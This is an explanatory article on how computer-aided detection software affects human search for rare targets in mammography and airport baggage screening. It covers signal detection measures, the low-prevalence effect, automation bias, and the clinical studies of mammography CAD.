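# Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography and Security Screening: How Algorithmic Aids Change Human Search for Rare Targets

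## What is rare-target search, and how is detection measured?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places in an image that may contain a target and leaves the decision to a person. CAD for mammograms (breast X-rays) has been on the market since 1998, and airports use similar software to find possible explosives in cabin bags. Screening mammograms and screening bags are both forms of rare-target search, in which a person looks through many images, nearly all of them harmless, for the few that contain something dangerous. Analysts who study satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons program do related work, with even fewer targets. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of performance in this kind of search, because someone who never reports a target will be right almost every time.

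BreastScreen Norway offers women aged 50 to 69 a mammogram every two years. A radiologist examines two views of each breast and gives each breast a score from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). A second radiologist scores the same images independently, which is called double reading. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a discussion about whether to recall the woman for further tests. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, found that the median reading took 35 seconds for the tenth case in a sitting and 23 seconds for the 150th. In Britain, readers work through batches of 30 to 50 women, usually without a break, at about two women a minute, according to the trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. In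 its first 20 years, the Norwegian program found cancer in 0.56% of examinations, or about one in 180, so a reader can finish several batches of that size without seeing a cancer.

At an airport checkpoint, a screener sits by an X-ray belt and searches the image of each cabin bag for guns, knives and bombs. Bags that look clean go back to their owners, and suspicious ones go to secondary search, where staff open them or test them for traces of explosive. Real threats are extremely rare. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) puts the share of bags with a target at about 2–4%. The share is that high only because airports raise it artificially through covert tests and threat image projection, which inserts fictional threat items into the X-ray images.

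### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a reader or screener judges 1,000 cases, of which 5 contain a target. The figures below are invented.

| | Called positive | Called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 4 hits | 1 miss | 5 |
| Target absent | 50 false alarms | 945 correct rejections | 995 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, here 0.5%. Sensitivity, also called the hit rate, is the share of target-present cases that the person calls positive (4 of 5, or 80%). Specificity is the share of target-absent cases that the person calls negative (945 of 995, or 95%). The remaining 5% is the false-alarm rate. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that contain a target, here only 4 of 54, or 7%. The percentage of correct answers is close to useless, because this person scores 94.9%, while a colleague who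 called every case negative would find no targets and score 99.5%.

Real screening resembles the table. The Norwegian data cover 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists, with 12,464 hits, 1,793 misses and 128,418 false alarms, giving a prevalence of just under 5 in 1,000, a sensitivity of 87.4%, a specificity of 95.6% and a PPV of about 9%. This sensitivity is an overestimate because Backmann and colleagues could count a miss only when the other radiologist had caught the cancer, and they left out interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one.

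PPV depends heavily on prevalence, which does not enter the formulas for sensitivity and specificity. If half of all cases contained a target, the person in the table would have a PPV of 94%. With 5 targets in 100,000 cases, it would fall below 0.1%, or more than a thousand false alarms for each hit, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. PPV also depends on what counts as a positive call. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), which collects American screening data, distinguishes three versions in its *Performance Measures*: the share of cancers among examinations that the radiologist read as abnormal, among those that led to a recommendation for biopsy, and among biopsies performed. Two studies can report very different PPVs because they counted at different stages.

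### Telling targets apart, and deciding when to speak up

Sensitivity and specificity each depend on how well a person can tell targets from harmless objects and on how much evidence that person requires before calling a case positive. Signal detection theory separates these two factors.

In this theory, every case gives the searcher some amount of evidence that a target is present, such as how suspicious a mammogram looks. Cases with a target look more suspicious on average than cases without one, but the two distributions overlap, so some harmless shadows look worse than some cancers. The searcher calls a case positive when the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. The hit rate is the proportion of target cases above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of harmless cases above it.

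The distance between the peaks of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is the measure of discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"). Psychologists often call it "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the medical term. Nobody can see the distributions inside a reader's head, but the two observed rates are enough to estimate the distance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching position on a normal curve. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the harmless distribution has a mean of 0, the target distribution has a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion sits at 0.5. The hit rate is then 0.9332 and the false-alarm rate 0.3085, so

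d′ = z(0.9332) − z(0.3085) = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00

which recovers the distance between the means. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell targets from harmless cases at all. A companion measure, c, gives the position of the criterion relative to the point midway between the two peaks, and equals −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. Here c is −0.50. Negative values mean a lenient criterion and positive values a strict one.

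Now keep the same two distributions and move only the criterion. Applied to 1,000 cases with 5 targets, the expected results are:

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits (of 5) | False alarms (of 995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 4.7 | 307 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 4.2 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 3.5 | 66 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 2.5 | 23 |

Every row has a d′ of 2. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. It runs from the corner where the person calls nothing positive to the corner where the person calls everything positive. Researchers can usually draw it without making people change their criterion, by asking for graded ratings and treating each boundary between two ratings as a separate criterion. A scale with five ratings, like the Norwegian one, gives four points on the graph, and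 researchers fit a curve to them.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a person who sees one target case and one harmless case side by side will pick out the target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1; a d′ of 2 corresponds to 0.92. d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, but the area does not require this. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the assumption of equal width is often doubtful and that a single pair of rates cannot test it. The area is a weaker measure when targets are rare, because it covers the whole curve, including parts where a screener would stop a third of all bags, a rate at which no airport operates.

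An aid is any algorithm that gives a human searcher marks, scores or advice. Suppose a clinic installs one and its readers' sensitivity rises from 69% to 84%, while their specificity falls from 93% to 84%. Both results are rows of the table above, so the readers may be no better at telling cancers from normal tissue than they were before. They could have got the same result unaided by recalling more women. Recalling more women might still be a good policy if a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, but it does not require software. To show that an aid improves discrimination, a study has to find a result above the old ROC curve, such as more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

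Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 Garland, then president of the Radiological Society of North America, noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that radiologists disagreed partly because they used different criteria.

In the Norwegian batches, after adjustment for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists, estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth case to 82.4% at the 300th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 96.8%. The readers seem mostly to have become stricter about what they would call suspicious. By the formulas above, d′ hardly changed, from 2.83 to 2.78, while c rose from 0.21 to 0.46. The fall in sensitivity alone would have suggested that tired readers were seeing less. The missing interval cancers make the absolute values of d′ too high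 and could hide some real loss of discrimination.

### How an aid can enter the task

In the simplest arrangement, the aid's marks appear together with the image. Many airports use explosives detection software this way. The software highlights areas that might contain explosives, and the screener decides on screen whether the alarm is genuine.

Mammography readers typically see CAD marks only after an unaided look. In the procedure that Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe in *Computer Aided Detection*, the reader interprets the mammogram as usual, switches on the marks, checks whether they point to anything overlooked, and revises the first judgment if necessary. The marks are meant to draw attention to a place, and the reader still decides what is there. Knowing that marks are coming may influence even the unaided look. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that it may make readers lean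 towards "no recall" on a doubtful case, since they expect more information in a moment.

An aid can also give one score or verdict for the whole case, which indicates how likely a target is but not where it might be. In the experiments in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants searched X-ray images of baggage for a knife with the help of a text message giving the aid's diagnosis of whether one was present.

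Software can sort cases before anyone looks at them. It can put the most suspicious cases at the front of the queue, or send cases with low scores to one reader and the rest to two. Sorting changes the prevalence in each group, and so changes the reader's task. Something similar happened informally in Norway, where the first three cases in a sitting yielded 7.2 hits per 1,000 readings, compared with 3.8 for cases after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues attribute this to radiographers or first readers telling others about suspicious images, which left fewer cancers in the rest of the batch.

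Finally, the aid can make the decision itself. Some airports send every bag with an explosives alarm straight to secondary search, so the screener cannot dismiss the alarm. Huegli and colleagues cite false-alarm rates of 6–20% for current systems, which means 60 to 200 extra searches for every 1,000 harmless bags. In principle, software could also clear cases without human review, but then nobody could catch the targets it missed.

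### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

When a person makes the final decision, the result depends on how that person responds to the aid. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which is acting on an aid's alarm, and reliance, which is refraining from action when the aid gives no alarm. The distinction grew out of an experiment with students, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, and Meyer later set it out in full in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Huegli and colleagues measure compliance as the share of flagged bags that screeners call positive, and reliance as the share of unflagged bags that screeners call negative.

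Neither compliance nor reliance is a mistake in itself. How much compliance makes sense depends on the aid's PPV, and how much reliance makes sense depends on how often the items it leaves unflagged are free of targets. When targets are rare, these two rates differ widely. The software that Huegli and colleagues simulated flagged 75% of explosives and 9% of harmless bags. At 5 targets per 1,000 bags, only about 4% of its alarms would be genuine, while 99.9% of the bags it left unflagged would be harmless. A screener could easily learn from this to dismiss alarms and trust the aid when it flags nothing. But an aid that never flagged anything would still be right about 99.5% of bags, so a long run of harmless unflagged bags is weak evidence that the aid can detect targets.

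Automation bias refers to errors that people make by following an aid's wrong output, including its failure to flag something, and would not have made unaided. Alberdi and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight, which divided the errors into commission and omission. A reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot, and an error of omission by passing over a cancer because the software left it unmarked. It is hard to establish that a reader would not have made the same error unaided. A reader who misses an unmarked cancer may have missed it because it was difficult to detect, so researchers need to know how often people miss the same cases without the aid.

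### Why the aid's own accuracy does not settle the matter

A buyer cannot infer how well people will do with an aid by testing the software alone, as Alberdi and colleagues explain. Suppose that a reader working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers and that an aid also marks 80. If both miss the same 20, the marks add nothing. If the aid marks all 20 that the reader would miss, a reader who made perfect use of it could find all 100. But the aid would then leave unmarked 20 cancers that the reader would have found alone. A reader who took the absence of a mark to mean no cancer, and also dismissed the marks on the 20 they had overlooked, would find only 60. The same two accuracy figures are therefore compatible with finding anywhere from 60 to 100 cancers. The result depends on how far the errors of reader and aid overlap, and on what the reader does when they disagree.

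An aid has its own criterion, usually set by its designer, and the resulting balance of misses and false alarms also affects how well people detect targets. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students watch a gauge for failures while doing a second task, and gave some of them aids that were right on 48 of 80 trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other missed 32 failures but raised no false alarms. Although the two aids were equally accurate, students detected failures less well with the one that gave false alarms.

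People may also make poor use of good advice. In the baggage experiments with the text message, the aid was 93% reliable, but participants performed about as well as if they had tossed a coin to decide whether to defer to it. The problem is not limited to baggage screening. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed studies of many kinds of task, covering 106 experiments according to MIT Sloan, their business school. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This benchmark is demanding, because a pair can fall short of it and still beat the unaided person. For a hospital or an airport that intends to keep a human in the job, the comparison with the unaided person is usually more useful, and it requires testing the aid with people.

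## Why do people miss targets that seldom appear?

The same person misses a larger share of targets when targets become rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The standard set by unaided search therefore changes with prevalence. Low prevalence also lowers PPV, even when the searcher's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, showed volunteers cluttered displays, somewhat like X-rayed bags, and asked whether each contained a tool. The volunteers could look as long as they liked and learned after each answer whether it was right. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

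Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite papers in which miss rates climb from 10% to 30–40% or more when only target prevalence changes. In one of those papers, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried to eliminate the effect in searches of simulated baggage for knives and guns. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, count seven attempts, including having two people search together, forcing slower responses and adding other targets that appeared often. The only one that helped was interrupting the low-prevalence work with short bursts of high-prevalence trials with feedback, but this also raised false alarms.

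### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

A person searching a bag decides whether each object could be a weapon and, if they find none, when to stop looking and clear the bag. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they accept an object as a target, and they stop sooner when they have found nothing. The point at which they stop is called the quitting threshold.

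Haste alone does not seem to explain why people miss rare targets. If people who answer "absent" nearly every time become quick and careless at it, they should also speed up at "present" when that is the routine answer. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, as expected with a more lenient criterion, but "present" answers were no faster. In their other experiment, prevalence rose and fell gradually over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time taken to answer "present" did not.

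People may search less thoroughly even when d′ stays stable. Someone who quits early misses some targets but also checks fewer harmless objects that could cause a false alarm. Hits and false alarms then fall together, which can look like a stricter criterion. Eye tracking helps to distinguish early quitting from a stricter criterion. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), people look at fewer objects per image as prevalence falls, which fits early quitting. Other eye-tracking studies, reviewed in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), found that people often never look directly at the rare targets they miss, and that when they do look at one, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common target.

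Experiments that changed the instructions also suggest that a stricter criterion for calling something a target contributes to these misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe an experiment in which people had to pick the object that most resembled the target, even if they thought no target was there. The prevalence effect disappeared, and people frequently picked the target when it was present. Other researchers then added a second step, in which people said whether the object they had picked really was a target, and the effect came back. This matters for detection aids because a mark can draw a person's eye to a neglected spot without making them more willing to call what is there a target.

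### Are the misses only slips of the finger?

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often did see the rare target, but only after pressing the key for "absent". They had 20 young adults search for tools in displays like those used in 2005, at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. Half of the participants could press another key during the next trial to reverse their last answer. Those who couldn't missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as prevalence fell. The group that could make corrections missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the prevalence effect was no longer statistically significant. Before corrections, this group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, about the same as the other group. Of the corrections, 94% turned a miss into a hit.

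Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They found this using simulated baggage, where targets are harder to recognize than a hammer among toys and birds. Hasty key presses clearly inflate miss rates in fast, easy laboratory tasks, and they probably account for some of the 30% miss rate in the 2005 experiment. But they cannot explain why people miss targets they never looked at.

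Hasty keypresses are unlikely to explain many missed cancers. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average, while radiologists, by their account, spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that radiologists' misses must have other causes, and cited a large laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) that had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. That study measured the area under the ROC curve, which stays the same when a reader's criterion shifts and the reader only moves along the curve. When Gur and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as expected if their criterion had shifted.

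### Radiologists and airport officers

To find out what happens in a working clinic, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal workload of a large academic hospital under fictitious names. They spread the cases over nine months, so that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and each case went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

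The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

From these rates, c is about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, the expected shift towards a stricter criterion at low prevalence. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at roughly 1.4 against 1.8. With only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic, that gap could be due to chance, or to the many other differences between the clinic and the laboratory. Evans and colleagues concede that more than prevalence changed, but argue that a cleaner experiment is impossible because radiologists would notice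 at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer, and nobody could have them read thousands of normal cases in a laboratory. They also point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

These cases were probably harder than usual, so the absolute figures may not hold for routine screening. Some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal, and the false-alarm rate of 20% is far above the 4% or so in the Norwegian screening data. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, which presents the work from the researchers' side, warns against reading the 30% as the hospital's overall miss rate. It still suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening, which is a large extrapolation from 50 selected cases. The study also lacks an unaided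 baseline, because the radiologists' workstations displayed CAD overlays, and the prevalence effect appeared despite that aid.

Newly trained airport officers show the same effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American officers as part of their final evaluation. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers got full feedback. The fifth returned to low prevalence without feedback. The officers detected a larger share of threats at high prevalence than at low. They also did better in the last block than in the first three and were more willing to report a threat, although practice may account for part of the improvement. Because these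 officers were new, the study provides little evidence about screeners with long experience, whereas the radiologists in the hospital study had between 5 and 30 years of experience.

### Feedback, warnings and wandering minds

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a target prevalence of 1–30% with one near 50%. On average, the criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in d′ was 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The estimated shift in criterion may be too large, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

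Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. In a 2025 experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe had experts and novices look for blast cells, a type of immature cell, in images of blood. With feedback, both groups became stricter about reporting blast cells when the cells were rare. Neither group did so significantly without it.

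Radiologists seldom learn promptly whether a cleared mammogram was really normal, so on this evidence, laboratory studies with constant feedback probably exaggerate the effect in the clinic. But withholding feedback does not reliably remove it. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed 31% of targets. The new airport officers also showed the effect, although they received no feedback in their low-prevalence blocks.

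Telling people about the problem does not cure it either. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. Changing what people believe about their own performance seems to work better. Caruso and colleagues report that Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, exaggerated the number of misses in their feedback to people screening mammograms, who then became too ready to see cancer. This reverses the usual bias, but it causes more false alarms and requires deceiving the screeners.

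Becker and colleagues mixed 50 extra trials, each with a known target and feedback afterwards, into 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a target. The students taking part found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, without a measurable rise in false alarms. Later experiments found that the feedback contributed less to this benefit than the belief that targets were more common, and that the benefit depended on the extra targets resembling the real ones. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts images of threats into X-rays of passengers' bags.

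Boredom may also contribute to misses. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people search for a T among Ls at a prevalence of either 10% or 50%, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether their minds had been on the task. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and when a target was present, mind wandering was more common in the low-prevalence group. In most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence added little once the models included mind wandering. However, Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains everything. It made "absent" answers slower, whereas low prevalence made them faster, so something else must be causing people to quit early.

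### The unaided baseline

Four results with comparable measurements give an idea of what an aid has to improve on.

| Experiment | Task | Misses when targets were rare | Misses at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues (2005) | Volunteers looking for tools | 30% (at 1% prevalence) | 7% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Volunteers looking for tools | 31% (at 2%) | 10% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | Volunteers looking for tools | 10% (at 2%) | 4% |
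| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists reading mammograms | 30% (at about 1%) | 12% |

Evans and colleagues cite miss rates of 20–30% for routine breast screening. The Norwegian figure of about 13% is lower partly because it excludes interval cancers.

Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. Readers who miss 30% of cancers, as in the clinic, would find 3.5 of them, and readers who miss 12%, as in the laboratory, would find 4.4. An aid that lowered the clinic miss rate to the laboratory rate would therefore help readers find about one more cancer per 1,000 women, and a trial would need tens of thousands of women in each arm to confirm the gain.

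Testing the aid in a laboratory where half of the cases contain cancer is far cheaper than testing it in the clinic, but it can misjudge how much the aid helps. Even without the aid, readers in the laboratory find most of the cancers they would miss in the clinic, and they are more willing to call a case positive. An aid that helps mainly by increasing that willingness could therefore appear useless in the laboratory but still help in the clinic. The test could also overstate the aid's benefit, because the aid's positive predictive value (PPV) is much higher at 50% prevalence, which gives readers better reason to heed its marks.

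There is little laboratory evidence on targets with a prevalence below 1%. The best substitute is data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analyzed millions of trials and found that detection varied with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these on only 27% of occasions, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice recognizing the rarest items, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the gap. Professional searchers also get little practice with some targets. Mitroff notes that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer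 itself, so a radiologist may seldom see it.

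## Did computer-aided detection make mammography more accurate?

In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CAD system for mammograms, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker. The FDA (1998) suggested that the device could help some women avoid a late diagnosis by pointing out abnormalities that radiologists would otherwise miss. The evidence for approval came from test sets, collections of old mammograms with known outcomes and a much higher share of cancers than a clinic sees. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reports that radiologists in studies found almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the device, compared with about 80 without it.

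Clinics were slow to adopt CAD until insurers paid for it. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. A law passed in 2000 required Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to pay more for mammograms that used advanced technology. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) took effect in April 2001. In 2002, Medicare paid a separate fee of $17.14 for CAD on each mammogram, and it raised the fee to $19.13 in March 2003, according to *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues' *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015).

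In an editorial, Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center gave further reasons for CAD's popularity, none of which depends on CAD improving detection. Manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography equipment, radiologists found the marks comforting, and a mark or its absence could help defend a malpractice suit. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) summarized the editorial for the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

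### The early evidence

Test sets can make CAD look better than it is. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal, including 31 from women later diagnosed with an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but they also called 24% of the cancer-free cases positive, up from 17%. These rates give a d′ of 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The radiologists found more cancers with CAD because they were more willing to call a case positive.

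Some early clinical studies used a sequential design, in which radiologists record a judgment before and after seeing the computer's marks. Freer and Ulissey published the best-known example in 2001, with 12,860 women at a breast center in Texas. The radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers on their own and the other eight with the help of the marks, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, according to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. That is about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer, no worse than the usual ratio in American screening.

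In a sequential study, CAD gets credit for every cancer found at the second look. The study cannot show how many of those cancers the radiologist would have found at the first look without expecting CAD marks to follow. Alberdi and colleagues conjectured that readers relax a little because they expect help. If they do, CAD gets credit for some cancers that readers missed at first only because they were expecting its help.

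Comparing detection before and after a clinic installs CAD avoids this problem but makes small gains hard to see. In *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*, radiologists at one practice credited CAD alone with nine of 341 cancers, an increase of about 3%, yet the practice found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both before and after it introduced CAD. The two results are consistent because a 3% increase would add only about 0.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms.

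### The 2007 study of American clinics

In April 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that started a long dispute. It was observational, meaning that the clinics had decided whether to use CAD. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. The researchers followed the women for a year, so their count of missed cancers includes interval cancers.

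Only seven facilities adopted CAD during the study, and their radiologists read 31,186 mammograms with it. The results at those seven were:

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Mammograms of women with cancer | 438 | 156 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| PPV of a positive reading | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 101 | 132 |
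| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Specificity and positive predictive value fell and biopsies rose by 19.7%, all statistically significant changes. The changes in sensitivity and in the number of cancers found were not significant. For every 1,000 women screened, the clinics recalled about 31 more, performed about three more biopsies and found 0.05 more cancers. Taken at face value, that is one extra cancer found for every 20,000 women screened, with 620 extra recalls.

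But the figure of 0.05 is too uncertain to take literally. A rough 95% interval from the same counts runs from 0.8 fewer cancers per 1,000 to 0.9 more. An aid that raised radiologists in the clinic to the standard Evans and colleagues saw in the laboratory would detect about one more cancer per 1,000, just outside that interval. Fenton's team estimated that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity with confidence would require some 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

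The team also gave a more favorable estimate of 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer. Assuming that the 3.6-point rise in sensitivity was real and applying it to the study's overall rate of 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms reproduces this estimate. Detection rose less than sensitivity because slightly fewer of the women screened after the change had cancer.

### What "lowered accuracy" means

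Fenton's team concluded that CAD was associated with reduced accuracy. The area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

The drop in accuracy came from more false positives. Radiologists did not find fewer cancers with CAD, and the American College of Radiology (2007) objected within weeks to the impression that they had. The study did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it could not establish whether women were better or worse off.

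The radiologists may not have become worse at telling cancers from normal tissue. At the seven facilities, d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, while the criterion, c, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. They seem to have simply called more cases positive, much as in the test-set study. The area under the curve came from a statistical model that used the radiologists' graded assessments, so it could show a loss that a single pair of rates would miss. However, the model compared CAD with all reading without it, including at the 36 facilities that never adopted it, so the result depends on how well the model adjusted for differences between facilities. The study provides good evidence that CAD increased recalls and weaker evidence that it impaired discrimination.

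### Objections to the 2007 study

*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) collected the reactions of radiologists and manufacturers. One complaint was that the groups were too different to compare. Women at the facilities without CAD were older and had denser breasts, and the radiologists there had more experience. These differences are a serious problem for the area under the curve, but they matter less for the increase in recalls, because the seven facilities served similar women before and after adopting CAD. Those facilities also began with a lower recall rate than the other 36 and ended with a higher one, so a drift towards the average does not by itself explain the increase.

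Critics also argued that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, that leaving out the first three months made little difference, and that the effects showed no sign of fading. He added that an 18-month learning period would itself be a concern. His answer is only partly convincing, because each radiologist had read an average of just 821 mammograms with CAD. At about five cancers per 1,000 women, each would have seen roughly four cancers, which is very little practice in judging when a mark deserves attention.

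The most substantive disagreement was about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. It often shows up as specks of calcium, which CAD tends to mark. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 cases per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. The ACR cited a statistically significant increase in the detection of DCIS, but the significant increase was in DCIS's share of all cancers found, which rose from 28% to 37%, and not in its detection rate.

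Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, saw the shift as a benefit because he believed most DCIS found by mammography becomes invasive. Fenton answered that many of these tumors may grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, or that ordinary mammography would catch them at an early invasive stage. Counting cancers undervalues CAD if Feig is right, because finding a cancer early is worth more than finding it late. If Fenton is right, some of the extra detections led to treatment the women did not need.

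Later evidence gave some support to both. In a 2013 study of Medicare patients by Fenton's team, women screened with CAD had more stage I invasive cancers and fewer at stages II to IV, as earlier detection should produce. Health Imaging, a trade magazine, reports that healthy women screened with CAD were also more likely to have further tests. The researchers said that detecting DCIS could bring both benefit and harm.

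### Larger studies of ordinary practice

Fenton's team studied the question again in 2011, using 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD and used it for an average of more than two years. The study included 1,013 women with cancer who were screened with CAD, more than six times as many as the earlier study. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

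The larger study found about five extra recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 31 in the 2007 study. The earlier estimate of the harm was probably too high, perhaps because the radiologists were inexperienced, the software was older or the seven clinics were unusual. The larger study also did not find the hoped-for benefit. Yee gives detection rates of 3.6 cancers per 1,000 before CAD and 3.2 afterwards, and the invasive tumors were no smaller, with a mean size of 18.6 mm before and 19.4 mm after. The fall in detection was statistically significant, but it does not show that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers. If sensitivity stayed the same, detection fell because fewer of the women screened had cancer.

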